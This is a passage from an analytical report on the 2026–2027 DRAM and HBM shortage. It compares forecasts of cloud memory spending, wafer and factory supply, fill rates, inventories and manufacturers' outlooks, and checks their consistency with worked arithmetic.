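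TrendForce did not present a 68% share for memory as a comfortable outcome, and it described two ways cloud companies might respond. One was to spend more. Nvidia and other suppliers can justify raising their own prices when memory is expensive, so a company may need a larger budget to buy the same number of AI chips. Cailian Press reported that Nvidia had already told customers to expect AI servers to cost about 15% more. If memory took 68% of spending and everything else stayed at $489 billion, the total would be about $1.53 trillion. In October TrendForce raised its 2027 spending forecast to just over $1.5 trillion, although it also raised its forecast for 2026.

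Alternatively, cloud companies could use less memory per system. TrendForce mentioned smaller RDIMM configurations, less HBM on future AI chips, and chips with a model's structure built permanently into the silicon. Cailian Press relayed an unconfirmed report that Nvidia was considering as little as 192 gigabytes of HBM for its Rubin Ultra chip, down from a planned maximum of 1 terabyte. A cut of that size would weaken Rana's argument that AI systems can't economise on memory.

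Larger budgets would support the prices that the 68% estimate depends on, while smaller memory configurations would reduce both memory's share of spending and the shortage. TrendForce said in July that a key variable to watch was the effect of memory costs on cloud companies' investment plans, since some of these companies were spending more cash than they brought in.

### Comparison with total memory sales

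Cloud companies can't buy more memory than the industry sells, so forecasts of total memory revenue provide another check. The table subtracts the cloud companies' implied memory spending from three such forecasts. The remainder would come from all other buyers, including makers of phones, PCs and cars, and AI firms outside the cloud group.

| Forecast of total memory revenue | 2026 | 2027 | Left for others, using TrendForce's shares | Left for others, using KB's shares |
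|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce (May) | $889bn | $1,283bn | $456bn, then $342bn (−25%) | $564bn, then $542bn (−4%) |
| Gartner (August) | $837bn | $1,076bn | $404bn, then $135bn (−67%) | $512bn, then $335bn (−35%) |
| Counterpoint Research (June) | $1,090bn | $1,520bn | $657bn, then $580bn (−12%) | $765bn, then $779bn (+2%) |

TrendForce's shares and Gartner's revenue forecast can't both be right. Together they imply that all other buyers would spend two-thirds less on memory in 2027, even though hardly anyone expected prices to fall that year. KB's shares fit Counterpoint's forecast well and TrendForce's May forecast fairly well, but they also don't fit Gartner's well.

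The mismatch with TrendForce's own total arises partly because the firm made its revenue forecast three months before it published the shares and had since raised its estimate of cloud spending. Cloud companies also buy a lot of memory inside finished servers, at a price that includes other firms' profit margins. If TrendForce included those margins, its $940 billion is more than the memory manufacturers would receive.

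The 68% estimate also conflicts with a forecast of AI server sales, and margins can't explain that mismatch. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected worldwide sales of AI servers to reach nearly $920 billion in 2027. If the 68% estimate were right, nine companies would spend more on memory alone than the whole world spends on AI servers, memory included. Memory for ordinary servers and separate storage systems makes up some of the difference, and cloud companies may buy some memory directly or pay for it in advance, but 68% still looks too high.

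The lowest estimates are also hard to reconcile with total memory revenue. MUFG put AI at about 70% of memory demand in 2026. If that is a share of revenue, it equals about $620 billion on TrendForce's May forecast, but a third of the nine companies' spending was less than $300 billion. At that share, AI buyers outside the group would have to spend more on memory than Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the other five combined. A share of around 40% for 2026 avoids the worst of both problems, which makes KB's estimate one of the more believable, even though most of the growth it describes comes from rising prices.

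## The supply estimate: wafers, HBM and new factories

Higher prices brought almost no extra memory in the short run. SK hynix's average DRAM price rose by around 65% in the first quarter of 2026, but the company sold no more bits than in the previous quarter, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share sale. Its factories were already running 24 hours a day, all year round. Supply in 2027 therefore depends mainly on what manufacturers had decided to build or convert by September 2026, and on how long the resulting chips take to reach customers.

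### Three ways to make more bits

A manufacturer can process more wafers, fit more bits on each wafer, or raise the share of chips on each wafer that work.

Processing more wafers takes years if it requires a new building, but converting an existing line is quicker. Samsung shut an old NAND factory at its Hwaseong campus, transferred the equipment and began expanding DRAM production at the site. *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines* (Chen, 2026) reports that general-purpose DRAM capacity would rise by about 15% by the end of 2026. TrendForce found that manufacturers were also switching lines between products less often in 2026, which increases output a little because each changeover takes production time.

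Manufacturers fit more bits on a wafer by moving production lines to a finer process. Samsung and SK hynix call the recent generations of DRAM process 1a, 1b and 1c, and Micron calls its latest 1-gamma. In December 2025 Micron expected 1-gamma to be the main source of its DRAM bit growth in 2026 and to produce most of its bits by the second half of the year, according to AllMind's *MU Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. The next generation will come too late to add much to supply in 2027. *Samsung advances 1d DRAM roadmap; pilot production eyed by end-2027* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Samsung hoped to start installing tools for its 1d process in the second quarter of 2027 and to begin volume production by the end of the year. Each new generation also adds steps to the several hundred a wafer already goes through, so a factory with the same equipment finishes fewer wafers a month.

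Yield is the share of chips that work. Dust, impurities and equipment errors ruin chips, and engineers raise the yield by tracking down the causes one at a time. This needs no new building and can show results within months, but the possible gain shrinks as the yield rises. Going from 60% to 80% gives a third more good chips from the same wafers, while going from 80% to 90% gives only an eighth more. Most of the benefit therefore comes early in the life of a manufacturing process.

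### Why HBM needs so much silicon

A manufacturer that switches wafers from conventional DRAM to HBM gets far fewer bits from them. KB estimated that HBM4 needs three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM. Micron's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, said that the ratio for HBM is more than three and rises with each generation, according to S&P Global (2026). SK hynix gave a ratio of at least two in an older announcement about its M15X factory, which fits Bhatia's claim of a rising ratio.

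Borecraft's *Samsung’s P4 HBM pivot tightens the 2027 DRAM crunch*, a summary of trade press reports drafted with AI assistance, lists the causes. They add up in the order in which the chips are made:

1. An HBM chip is larger than a DDR5 chip of the same capacity. It needs room for the vertical connections, known as through-silicon vias, and for the circuits that send data over a much wider interface. Fewer chips fit on the wafer.
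2. The manufacturer has to etch the vertical holes and fill them with metal. These extra steps take up equipment and cleanroom space, and each one can introduce faults.
3. Machines then grind the wafer down so that a stack of 8 or 12 chips is not too tall. Thin silicon cracks and warps easily.
4. The manufacturer tests the chips and keeps only those good enough to stack, because one bad chip can ruin the others in its stack.
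5. Some stacks fail during assembly. If each layer bonds successfully 98% of the time, about 85% of 8-layer stacks survive but only 78% of 12-layer stacks.

These losses multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that HBM takes 1.8 times as much silicon per bit as DDR5, that 80% as many chips survive thinning and testing, and that 75% of those end up in working stacks. HBM then needs 1.8 ÷ (0.80 × 0.75), or three times, as much wafer capacity per bit as DDR5.

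Another illustrative example shows the effect on total supply. A manufacturer has 100 wafers, each of which yields three units of memory if used for conventional DRAM or one if used for HBM. The manufacturer raises HBM's share from 20 wafers to 30.

| Units of memory | 20 wafers of HBM | 30 wafers of HBM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Conventional DRAM | 240 | 210 | −12.5% |
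| Total | 260 | 240 | −7.7% |

To get back to 260 units with HBM still at 30% of wafers, the manufacturer would have to process about 8% more wafers. PC and phone makers would still be worse off, since conventional output would be 5% below its starting level. Restoring conventional output too would take 14% more wafers instead of 8%. The exact ratio doesn't matter much here, since total output falls by 5.6% with a ratio of two and by 8.8% with a ratio of four.

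A shift of roughly this size looked likely. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts that HBM shipments will grow 50–60% in bits in 2027 and still fall short of demand. This is partly because conventional DRAM was also scarce, so manufacturers could spare fewer wafers for HBM. TrendForce also doubted that the 12-layer version of the next generation, HBM4e, would pass customers' tests and reach good yields on time. From the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia was considering 8-layer stacks and ordinary HBM4 for its Rubin Ultra chip. Shorter stacks would spread the same amount of HBM over more processors.

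Zafar notes that the shift to HBM can also reverse if customers refuse the manufacturers' HBM prices. In the example, cutting HBM from 30 wafers to 20 would raise total output by 8% without any new machines. But TrendForce forecast 50–60% growth in HBM, which suggests it expected customers to pay.

### When the new factories open

SK hynix's prospectus gives dates for its own factories. Borecraft summarises Korean reports about Samsung's, and MarketBeat (2025) covers Micron's announcement about Idaho.

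| Factory | Opening | Contribution to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | Cleanroom October 2025, first wafers in early 2026 | Rising output, with a focus on HBM |
| Samsung P4, Pyeongtaek | New line of 100,000–120,000 wafers a month by early 2027 | Substantial, but mostly HBM |
| SK hynix Yongin, first phase | Cleanroom in early 2027 | Small, late in the year |
| Micron ID1, Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027 | Almost none |
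| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | Output increasing in 2027–28 | Small at best |

The Cheongju plant was the only one likely to add output in 2026, according to Digital Today, which also warned that Samsung might not achieve stable production and good yields on its new P4 line until after 2027. Manufacturers moved their schedules forward, but only by months. SK hynix moved the opening of the first Yongin cleanroom from May 2027 to February, Digital Today reported. In September 2025 Micron expected its first Idaho wafers in the second half of 2027, and by December it was aiming for mid-2027. Micron's second Idaho factory will add capacity only after 2028.

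SK hynix's opening dates are for the cleanroom, a hall with filtered air, and don't include the time needed to install equipment. When demand is strong, some machines take more than a year to arrive, so manufacturers reserve delivery slots early. Engineers then have to install and adjust hundreds of tools. The first wafers spend months in production, and then the chips have to be packaged and tested. Large customers test them again before accepting them. At M15X, the first wafers came three to five months after the cleanroom opened. At that pace, Yongin would start its first wafers around the middle of 2027 and have chips to sell in the autumn at the earliest.

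Micron's Idaho plant shows how long a new factory takes to add supply. In an interview about three years after the company broke ground, Micron vice-president Christopher Moore said that the plant would start up in mid-2027 but that customers would see no meaningful output until 2028. Tom's Guide quotes the interview in *Someone asked me today how long the DRAM supply shortage would last*.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a factory starts its first wafers on 1 July 2027 and increases production steadily until it reaches full capacity 18 months later, and that each wafer takes four months to become chips that a customer accepts. The factory would deliver about 1% of its full annual capacity in 2027 and about 44% in 2028. Even if it started three months earlier, it would deliver less than 6% in 2027.

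### Where the money is going

Manufacturers were investing heavily by then. Deloitte expected the three biggest to raise their combined capital expenditure by nearly 340% between 2024 and 2027. SK hynix spent 8.3 trillion won on property, plant and equipment in 2023, 15.9 trillion in 2024 and 27.5 trillion in 2025, and planned to spend considerably more in 2026.

The low figure for 2023 helps explain the shortage. SK hynix lost 9.1 trillion won that year during a memory glut, and had little reason to build new factories. Factories take years to build, so supply in 2027 partly reflects what manufacturers were willing to spend in 2023 and 2024.

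Most of the newer investment will raise output only after 2027. 鲍 reports in *美光电话会* that Micron planned to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year, which began in September 2026, and more in the second half. In December 2025 it had planned to spend about $20 billion in all of its 2026 financial year. Most of the increase was for buildings rather than equipment, so it can add hardly anything to output in 2027.

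The largest announcements cover even longer periods, so their totals are nearly useless for estimating supply in 2027. SK hynix said in June that it would spend 1,100 trillion won (about $710 billion) on three South Korean sites over the coming decades. *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company moved its Yongin plans forward by 12 years but warned that even this would not meet projected demand. In July, Samsung and SK hynix together announced a $518 billion expansion (Killian, 2026, *Samsung And SK Hynix Launch Huge $518 Billion Chip Plant Expansion*).

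Tom's Hardware reported that SK hynix has pledged to double its wafer capacity within five years. That is an average increase of about 15% a year, but the increase will probably be smaller at first because the first Yongin factory will open in six phases, the last of which is not due until the end of 2030.

### Forecasts of output in 2027

Forecasts of supply growth in 2027 ranged from about 5% to 60%, mostly because they counted different things. The lowest figure comes from SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment suppliers. According to Tom's Guide, the analyst Jukan Choi cited SEMI's data in a February 2026 post to say that DRAM production capacity would grow by only 4.8% a year through 2030. In April, Digital Today reported a Counterpoint Research forecast of about 7.5% growth in production by the major manufacturers. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026)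 contains an early estimate for RDIMMs.

| Forecast | What it counts | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| SEMI, February | DRAM production capacity | 4.8% a year to 2030 |
| Counterpoint Research, April | Major manufacturers' production | About 7.5% |
| TrendForce, 9 July | RDIMM bits | 15–20% |
| TrendForce, 4 August | HBM bits | 50–60% |
| TrendForce, 25 August | Server DRAM and HBM bits together | 27% |
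| Daishin, 9 September | All DRAM output worldwide | Low 20s |

SEMI's figure is probably a count of wafers, so it leaves out gains from denser chips and better yields. If wafer capacity grows 4.8%, the average wafer must hold about 16% more bits to meet Daishin's forecast, even though more of the wafers will go to HBM. That is ambitious but possible while manufacturers are converting so many lines. SEMI's figure also predates the faster building plans of June 2026. Counterpoint's figure may also refer to wafers. It is hard to interpret because Digital Today took it from the website Gigazine, which was summarising the Japanese newspaper Nikkei.

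TrendForce's three forecasts are consistent with one another. At the midpoint of each range, a 17.5% rise in RDIMMs and a 55% rise in HBM combine to give 27% if HBM makes up about a quarter of the bits, which is plausible. The RDIMM estimate may be a bit low because it rests on the preliminary guidance that manufacturers gave customers in the second quarter, and sellers about to negotiate prices have little reason to promise ample supply.

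Daishin's forecast is harder to reconcile with TrendForce's. TrendForce estimated that HBM and RDIMMs would make up 51% of DRAM bits in 2026. If that half grows 27% and total output grows 22%, all other DRAM has to grow by about 17%. That is a lot for a category used largely in phones and PCs, because TrendForce expected smartphone and notebook shipments to fall in 2027 and manufacturers were giving servers priority. Some of the growth could come from the low-power DRAM in Nvidia's servers, but Nvidia halved the amount in its next Vera Rubin modules because it expected supply to stay short through 2027. If the other half didn't grow, total DRAM output would rise by only about 14%. Daishin's estimate therefore looks to be in the upper part of a plausible range.

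Either figure would be respectable by past standards. Culpium's *What SK Hynix's IPO Prospectus Doesn't Tell You* calculates that SK hynix's bit shipments have grown by about 11% a year since 2020, a period that includes the 2023 downturn. Supply could therefore grow faster than usual in 2027 and still fall short of demand by enough to make the market historically tight. Gartner likewise forecast that new capacity would arrive in 2027 but that the market would stay tight.

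### What could raise supply

Samsung's progress with its 1c process is the most likely source of extra memory in 2027. Financial News put the yield at about 80% in September, and some analysts thought this would let Samsung use the process for some conventional DRAM as well as HBM4. The new Pyeongtaek line was due to run more than 100,000 wafers a month, so even a modest share for DDR5 would add meaningfully to supply. But much of the yield improvement had already happened, which left less to gain. Daishin's forecast probably included some of the gain too, since it expected better productivity to support Samsung's profits.

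China's CXMT could also add supply. Tom's Guide reported in February that the PC maker Acer was looking at smaller suppliers like CXMT. CXMT's share of DRAM revenue doubled in less than a year, but its output almost certainly grew much less than that suggests. It sells mostly conventional DRAM, whose price was rising sharply while HBM4 contract prices stayed flat, and that price difference alone would raise its share of revenue.

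If CXMT makes about a tenth of the world's DRAM bits and increases its output by 30% in 2027, it will add three percentage points to world supply. That would help makers of phones and PCs in particular, and it would let the three big manufacturers send more of their own chips to data centres. But a forecast of worldwide output such as Daishin's should already include this growth. CXMT would have to grow much faster than forecasters assumed to change the supply estimate significantly, and American export controls restrict the equipment it can buy. Morningstar's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix’s Record US IPO Tests the AI Trade’s Hottest Corner* quotes an analyst, Yu, who expected Chinese producers to help ease the shortage over two years, together with Samsung, Micron and the Yongin factory. Yu estimated that the factory alone would add roughly 60% to SK hynix's capacity, but only by 2030.

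After earlier gluts, manufacturers also had reason not to build as fast as they could. In its prospectus, SK hynix warns that it may delay or drop projects if the market changes. Such warnings are routine, but TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) also forecast that manufacturers would open new lines in phases and adjust output to actual demand to protect their profits. Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, argued that the real danger might come when the new factories start production.

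This caution is unlikely to reduce output much in 2027, because high prices give manufacturers a strong reason to fill their existing lines, and most decisions still open in late 2026 concerned 2028 and later. A cautious company can put up the building early, since that takes longest, and buy the machines in stages, leaving part of the building empty if orders weaken. If demand holds up, it can equip a finished cleanroom much sooner than it could build a new one, although machines that take over a year to arrive would still delay the extra supply.

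## How large the gap was expected to be

Published estimates of how far DRAM supply fell short of demand ranged from 1% to about 50%, mostly because they used different measures. Forecasters and journalists often treated these measures as interchangeable.

| Measure | What it compares | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth gap | Growth in demand with growth in supply | KB: over 10 points in 2027 |
| Sufficiency ratio | A year's supply with the same year's demand | TrendForce: −1% to −2% for DRAM in 2026, wider in 2027 |
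| Fill rate | Memory delivered with memory requested | KB: about 60% for DRAM in late 2025 |
| Lead time | Date of order with date of delivery | KB: up to 52 weeks for some server DDR5 in September 2026 |

### From growth rates to a shortfall

A TrendForce release that TechPowerUp reposted defines the sufficiency ratio as the surplus of supply compared with demand. At −1.5%, the middle of the range that TrendForce gave for 2026, supply covers 98.5% of demand. To carry this into 2027, multiply it by the growth in supply and divide by the growth in demand. Daishin expected supply to grow by a little over 20%, say 22%, and adding KB's 10 points makes demand growth 32%:

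98.5% × 1.22 ÷ 1.32 = 91%

Manufacturers would then leave about 9% of demand unmet. The exact growth rates have little effect on this figure. If supply grew 14% or 27% and demand grew 10 points faster, the share of demand met would stay within half a point of 91%. The share met in 2026 has a much larger effect. If manufacturers met only 60% of demand that year, the same growth rates would lower the share to 55% in 2027.

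KB's growth gap and TrendForce's 2026 shortfall may not be compatible, though. According to Digital Today, Daishin expected around the start of 2026 that DRAM demand would grow more than 30% that year and output 20%, a gap as wide as the one KB forecast for 2027. If demand really outgrew supply by that much and supply still ended up only 1.5% short, there must have been a surplus of nearly 7% in 2025. That is hard to believe, because manufacturers' stocks were almost depleted by the end of that year. Daishin based its demand figure on customers' purchase orders, which tend to exceed real needs in a shortage, while TrendForce presumably counted something closer to actual use. If KB's growth gap also came from orders, the estimate that supply would cover 91% of demand is too pessimistic. With a gap of 5 points instead of 10, supply would cover nearly 95%.

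The calculation also works only for DRAM. KB applied its growth gap to NAND as well, but TrendForce expected the NAND sufficiency ratio to turn positive in 2027.

Even a 9% shortfall would be severe for some buyers, because manufacturers would not spread it evenly. HBM and server RDIMMs make up about half of all DRAM bits. If manufacturers met that half of demand in full, everyone else would get about 82% of what they wanted.

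### Where the 60% figures come from

Manufacturers described much larger shortfalls in their own order books. In December 2025 Micron expected to meet only "half to two-thirds" of demand from its key customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron outlines grim outlook for DRAM supply in first earnings call*. PC Gamer's *Memory crisis and sky high DRAM prices could run past 2028* put Samsung's fill rate at 70%. KB estimated about 60% for the whole market, a figure still cited nine months later in 이데일리's *'삼전닉스 반등' 걱정된다면 보세요…AI 우려 무색 '주문 폭주'* (2026). By late November 2026 the head of Micron's Japanese subsidiary put the rate at about 50%, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026).

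A fill rate of 60% leaves 40% of orders unfilled, but the share of real demand that goes unmet is likely smaller, because many orders are inflated and a buyer whom Micron turns away may still get its memory from Samsung. The rate can also change quickly, as it did at the end of the previous boom. TrendForce's *Server DRAM Contract Prices to Fall by Over 20% QoQ in 1Q19* (2019) puts the fill rate for server DRAM at 90% in the last quarter of 2018 and 120% in the next. Factories can't raise output by a third in three months, so most of the rise must have come from customers, who had plenty of stock and cut their orders. A rate of 50–60% suggests a much tighter market than in late 2018, but some of the unfilled orders could disappear just as quickly.

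Lead times imply a gap of similar size. 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK하이닉스, 3분기 190조 육박...또 사상 최대*, reports KB's estimate that buyers of high-capacity server DDR5 were waiting up to 52 weeks, compared with a normal six. If this was a simple queue that grew by those 46 weeks over one year, customers ordered 98 weeks' worth of output while manufacturers delivered 52. The resulting fill rate of 53% is close to KB's estimate of less than 50% for server DRAM in late 2025. But 52 weeks was the longest wait, not the average, and a queue also includes inflated orders.

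The best-known 60% figure comes instead from an April 2026 Nikkei Asia report that the top American and South Korean suppliers were raising DRAM production "at a pace that will meet only about 60% of demand". Mujtaba's *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027* quotes that sentence and relays two growth rates from the report. Production would have to grow 12% a year to satisfy demand, and Counterpoint Research expected it to grow 7.5%. Dividing 7.5 by 12 gives 62.5%, so the 60% is almost certainly the share of the necessary *increase* that manufacturers had planned.

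The 60% figure contradicts the growth rates beside it if it means the share of total demand that supply will meet. If supply meets only 60% of demand, output must rise by two-thirds to close the gap, which would take four and a half years at 12% a year even if demand stopped growing. If instead the market starts in balance and output grows 7.5% a year for two years instead of the required 12%, supply would cover 92% of demand.

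This is very close to the 91% calculated from TrendForce's and KB's figures, though partly by luck. Counterpoint's 7.5% probably refers to wafer capacity, not bits, since KB forecast almost the same growth in DRAM capacity for 2026, 7.7%, in The Asia Business Daily.

Later versions moved further from the original. Mujtaba's own headline presented a pace of expansion as a level of supply. Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* applied the figure to high-bandwidth memory alone, although Nikkei's sentence was about DRAM. With supply growing 22%, demand would have to double for coverage to fall from 98.5% in 2026 to an actual 60% in 2027.

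### Why a small shortfall can multiply the price

A shortfall of 9% can raise prices to several times their old level. Suppose ten companies each need one memory module to finish a server, but there are only nine modules. The price rises until the company that values a finished server least gives up. How high it goes depends on what the server is worth to that company, which may be many times the module's old price. If there were eleven modules, sellers would undercut one another until the price approached the cost of production.

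Deloitte estimates that memory makes up a quarter of an AI rack's component cost, so doubling the price of memory would raise that cost by 25%. If the memory doesn't arrive, the buyer has spent the other three-quarters on equipment that can't run.

Economists describe this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The lower it is, the further the price has to rise to bring demand down to the available supply. The table assumes that the elasticity stays constant as the price rises.

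| Fall in purchases per 1% price rise | Price needed to cut demand by 9% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 times the old price |
| 0.5% | 1.2 times |
| 0.2% | 1.6 times |
| 0.1% | 2.6 times |
| 0.05% | 6.6 times |

TrendForce expected server DRAM to end 2026 at about six times its mid-2025 price, which would fit near the bottom of the table. The true elasticity is uncertain. Patel and colleagues call it "always a hot debate" and at one point describe memory demand as elastic, which would fit near the top.

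The size of the gap probably depends on how long buyers have to adjust. A cloud company can't redesign its servers within a quarter, but over a few years it can choose designs that need less memory. Phone and notebook makers are likely to adjust sooner.

This may also help explain how a sufficiency ratio of only −1% to −2% could coincide with such extreme prices. If a phone maker would have bought memory at 2025 prices but cut production because memory became too expensive, the memory it no longer buys may not count as unmet demand. The ratio would then measure only the shortage that remained after high prices had driven some buyers away.

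### Less than ten days of stock

KB estimated that Samsung and SK hynix had less than 10 days of stock in the third quarter of 2026. At that level, they could sell little more than they made. Around the start of the year, Daishin had estimated stocks at two to three weeks for DRAM and about six weeks for NAND.

If both brokerages measured DRAM stocks in the same way, the fall from two or three weeks to 10 days released between 4 and 11 days of sales, or 1–3% of a year's total. That is about the size of the shortfall TrendForce estimated for 2026, so manufacturers could have covered much of it from stock. The remaining 10 days would cover less than a third of a 9% shortfall in 2027, which would equal 33 days of demand.

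Two days after KB's note, Financial News' *Production Rises Amid AI Boom, Pushing Samsung Electronics and SK hynix Inventories* (2026) appeared to contradict it. The article cited half-year filings showing that Samsung Electronics and SK hynix's combined semiconductor inventories had risen from 43.1 trillion won to 56.0 trillion in the six months to the end of June. Investors could already have known this when KB published, since Newsway's *삼성, 메모리 반도체 부족하다더니···재고자산 10兆 급증, 왜?* (2026) had covered the increase on 18 August.

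Both claims can be true, because most of the inventory was unfinished and customers couldn't use it yet. Companies count a wafer as inventory throughout its months in the factory. Unfinished goods made up 80% of the 38.1 trillion won of inventory held by Samsung's chip division, and more than 80% of the increase. The division's total also includes processors and chips that Samsung makes for other companies. At SK hynix, unfinished goods made up about half of the 3.7 trillion won increase. Newsway also found a large rise there in raw materials and supplies, which customers couldn't use either.

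SK hynix's results allow a rough check of KB's claim. *SK하이닉스, 새역사… 분기 매출 104조 돌파* (이, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue rose 32% from the second quarter to 104.6 trillion won, and operating profit rose 38% to 83.3 trillion. These figures imply second-quarter costs of about 19 trillion won. The company's June inventory, including raw materials and unfinished chips, was 18 trillion won, or nearly three months of costs. Ten days of costs would be about 2 trillion won, so KB's claim holds for SK hynix only if finished memory made up no more than about 12% of the inventory. That is plausible for a company whose products take months to make.

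Other evidence supports this. Micron's unfinished goods rose by $768 million between the end of November 2025 and the end of May 2026, while its finished goods fell by $521 million. Samsung and SK hynix also lowered by 9.9% and 16.5%, respectively, their allowances for inventory that may lose value. Companies usually have to raise these allowances when unsold chips pile up.

Still, none of this confirms the figure of 10 days. The reported totals don't show how much finished memory either company held, and they are for 30 June, while KB's estimate was for the following quarter. They also don't show how much memory was still being made. The value of Samsung's unfinished goods grew by about a third in six months, but if that had meant a third more bits in production, the shortage should have eased by the autumn. More likely, the value rose because companies record inventory at what it cost to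 make, and HBM4 takes far more silicon per bit than ordinary DRAM, so the same number of bits appears as a larger sum in won.

### Comparison with earlier shortages

Others had used superlatives before KB. Patel and colleagues wrote of a "once-in-four-decades" shortage in February 2026, and TechInsights' *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* (2026) described a gap of "historic proportions" in April. The boom of 2017 and 2018 is the most useful comparison because data centres drove it too.

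In September 2017, TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight; Annual Growth for 2018 Forecast at 19.6%* (2017) forecast that supply would grow by 19.6% in 2018 and demand by 20.6%. The three big manufacturers planned to increase their wafer starts by only 5–7%, and no new factory would be ready before 2019. TrendForce considered 19.6% low, yet Daishin's forecast of supply growth for 2027 was only slightly higher. The main difference in 2027 would be demand, which KB expected to outgrow supply by more than 10 percentage points, compared with one point in the 2018 forecast.

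Price increases differ even more. TrendForce reported in *3Q17 DRAM Revenue Hit a New High With a 16.2% Sequential Increase* that contract prices rose about 5% in the third quarter of 2017, and it expected server DRAM prices to rise a further 6–10% in the fourth. In the third quarter of 2026, when the boom was supposedly slowing, conventional DRAM prices rose 13–18%, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 3분기 영업익 180조 넘나…메모리 호황에 실적 질주*.

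| | 2017–18 | 2025–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast growth gap for the next year | 1 point (2018) | Over 10 points (2027) |
| Server DRAM fill rate | 90% (Q4 2018) | Below 50% (Q4 2025) |
| Quarterly rise in DRAM contract prices | About 5% (Q3 2017) | 90–95% (Q1 2026), 13–18% (Q3 2026) |

The fill rate for the earlier boom is from the last quarter of 2018, when the boom was nearly over, and may have been lower at its height, so comparing prices is safer. Samsung's average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was about 270% above the 2025 average, according to its quarterly report, as summarised in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026).

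Profits were exceptional too. SK hynix's operating profit was about 80% of its third-quarter revenue. The leading suppliers of 1993 and 1994 had gross margins well above 50%, but a company's gross margin is higher than its operating margin because it excludes costs such as research and administration.

Stock levels are the weakest part of the historical comparison because both the 2017–2018 benchmark and the recent figure come from KB. It reported in October 2025 that manufacturers already held less stock than during the boom of 2017 and 2018, and later estimated that stocks had since fallen by about half. Daishin also drew a comparison with 2017 and 2018, but said only that more companies were now trying to secure memory.

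By September 2026 the shortage had not yet lasted unusually long. TrendForce (2017) counted six consecutive quarters, starting in the third quarter of 2016, in which demand for NAND exceeded supply. A shortage that began in the third quarter of 2025 would reach six quarters at the end of 2026 and ten at the end of 2027. Herbst (2026) reported in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese module maker, thought supply and demand were unlikely to balance before late 2028. The DRAM shortage that TrendForce described in September 2017 had become a surplus by the first quarter of 2019, about six quarters later.

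## What manufacturers and module makers said

Around 10 July 2026, SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told Reuters that 2027 would be the industry's worst year ever for supply and that demand would exceed supply beyond 2030, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026). KB's note calling 2027 the tightest year in history followed on 27 July. Samsung and Micron also expected a worse shortage in 2027 than in 2026, but neither forecast as far ahead as SK hynix.

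### Forecasts for 2027 and later

Samsung first warned of a worse shortage in April, when memory executive Kim Jaejune told analysts after the first-quarter results that orders already received for 2027 pointed to a wider gap between supply and demand than in 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Samsung chip income soars nearly 50-fold for record quarterly profit*. On its 30 July call, Samsung (2026) said it expected the gap to become "much wider" in 2027. It also expected the shortage to continue into 2028, because a new factory takes more than three and a half years to produce its first wafers after work on it starts, as The Asia Business Daily's *[Conference Call] Samsung Electronics* reports.

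Samsung also expected a worse 2027 because unmet demand from 2026 would carry over. That is true of some buyers. A cloud company that can't finish a server in 2026 will probably still want the memory in 2027, but a phone maker that drops a cheap model won't make twice as many the next year. How much demand carries over also depends on which estimate of the 2026 shortfall is right. TrendForce's 1–2% would add very little to 2027 demand. The 40% of orders that KB thought manufacturers were leaving unfilled would add a great deal, but many of those orders were probably inflated.

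Micron's outlook for 2028 worsened for buyers over the summer. In June, chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra expected the market to stay tight beyond 2027 and supply to improve gradually in 2028, according to 杨, in *手握千亿美元保底长单！美光CEO：内存已成AI时代战略资产*. By about 1 October, he expected conditions in both 2027 and 2028 to be "much tighter" than in 2026 and could not say when supply and demand would balance, according to *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026), which quotes his prepared remarks. The two statements are compatible if demand grows faster than the new supply.

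| Who | When (2026) | How bad 2027 would be | When the shortage would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | April | Wider gap than in 2026 | No date |
| Micron | June | Still tight | After 2027 |
| SK hynix | About 10 July | Worst year ever | After 2030 |
| KB | 27 July, 7 September | Tightest in history | No date, but record profits for three years |
| Samsung | 30 July | Worse than 2026 | 2028 or later |
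| Daishin | 9 September | Worse than 2026 | No date |
| Micron | About 1 October | "Much tighter" than 2026 | After 2028 |
| SK hynix | 28 October | Demand still above supply | 2030 |
| Team Group | 2 November | Worst until the end of June | Second half of 2028 at the earliest |

### Whether analysts and manufacturers are independent

Kwak had already made the same superlative claim as KB, which added figures for the growth gap, memory's share of AI spending and days of stock. Samsung said in July only that its inventories were "significantly low". In October, SK hynix said it expected "achievable" DRAM demand to grow by a mid-20s percentage in 2027, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会：DRAM和HBM产能售罄至2029年*. "Achievable" presumably means demand that manufacturers can satisfy, so the figure is closer to a supply forecast. It is slightly above Daishin's and neither supports nor contradicts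 KB's growth gap.

Manufacturers predicted a longer shortage than analysts did. Counterpoint Research was confident of growth only until mid-2027. In *Samsung Electronics*, Morningstar expected the market to turn in 2029, after manufacturers added a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028. Of these, only SK hynix forecast a shortage lasting until 2030.

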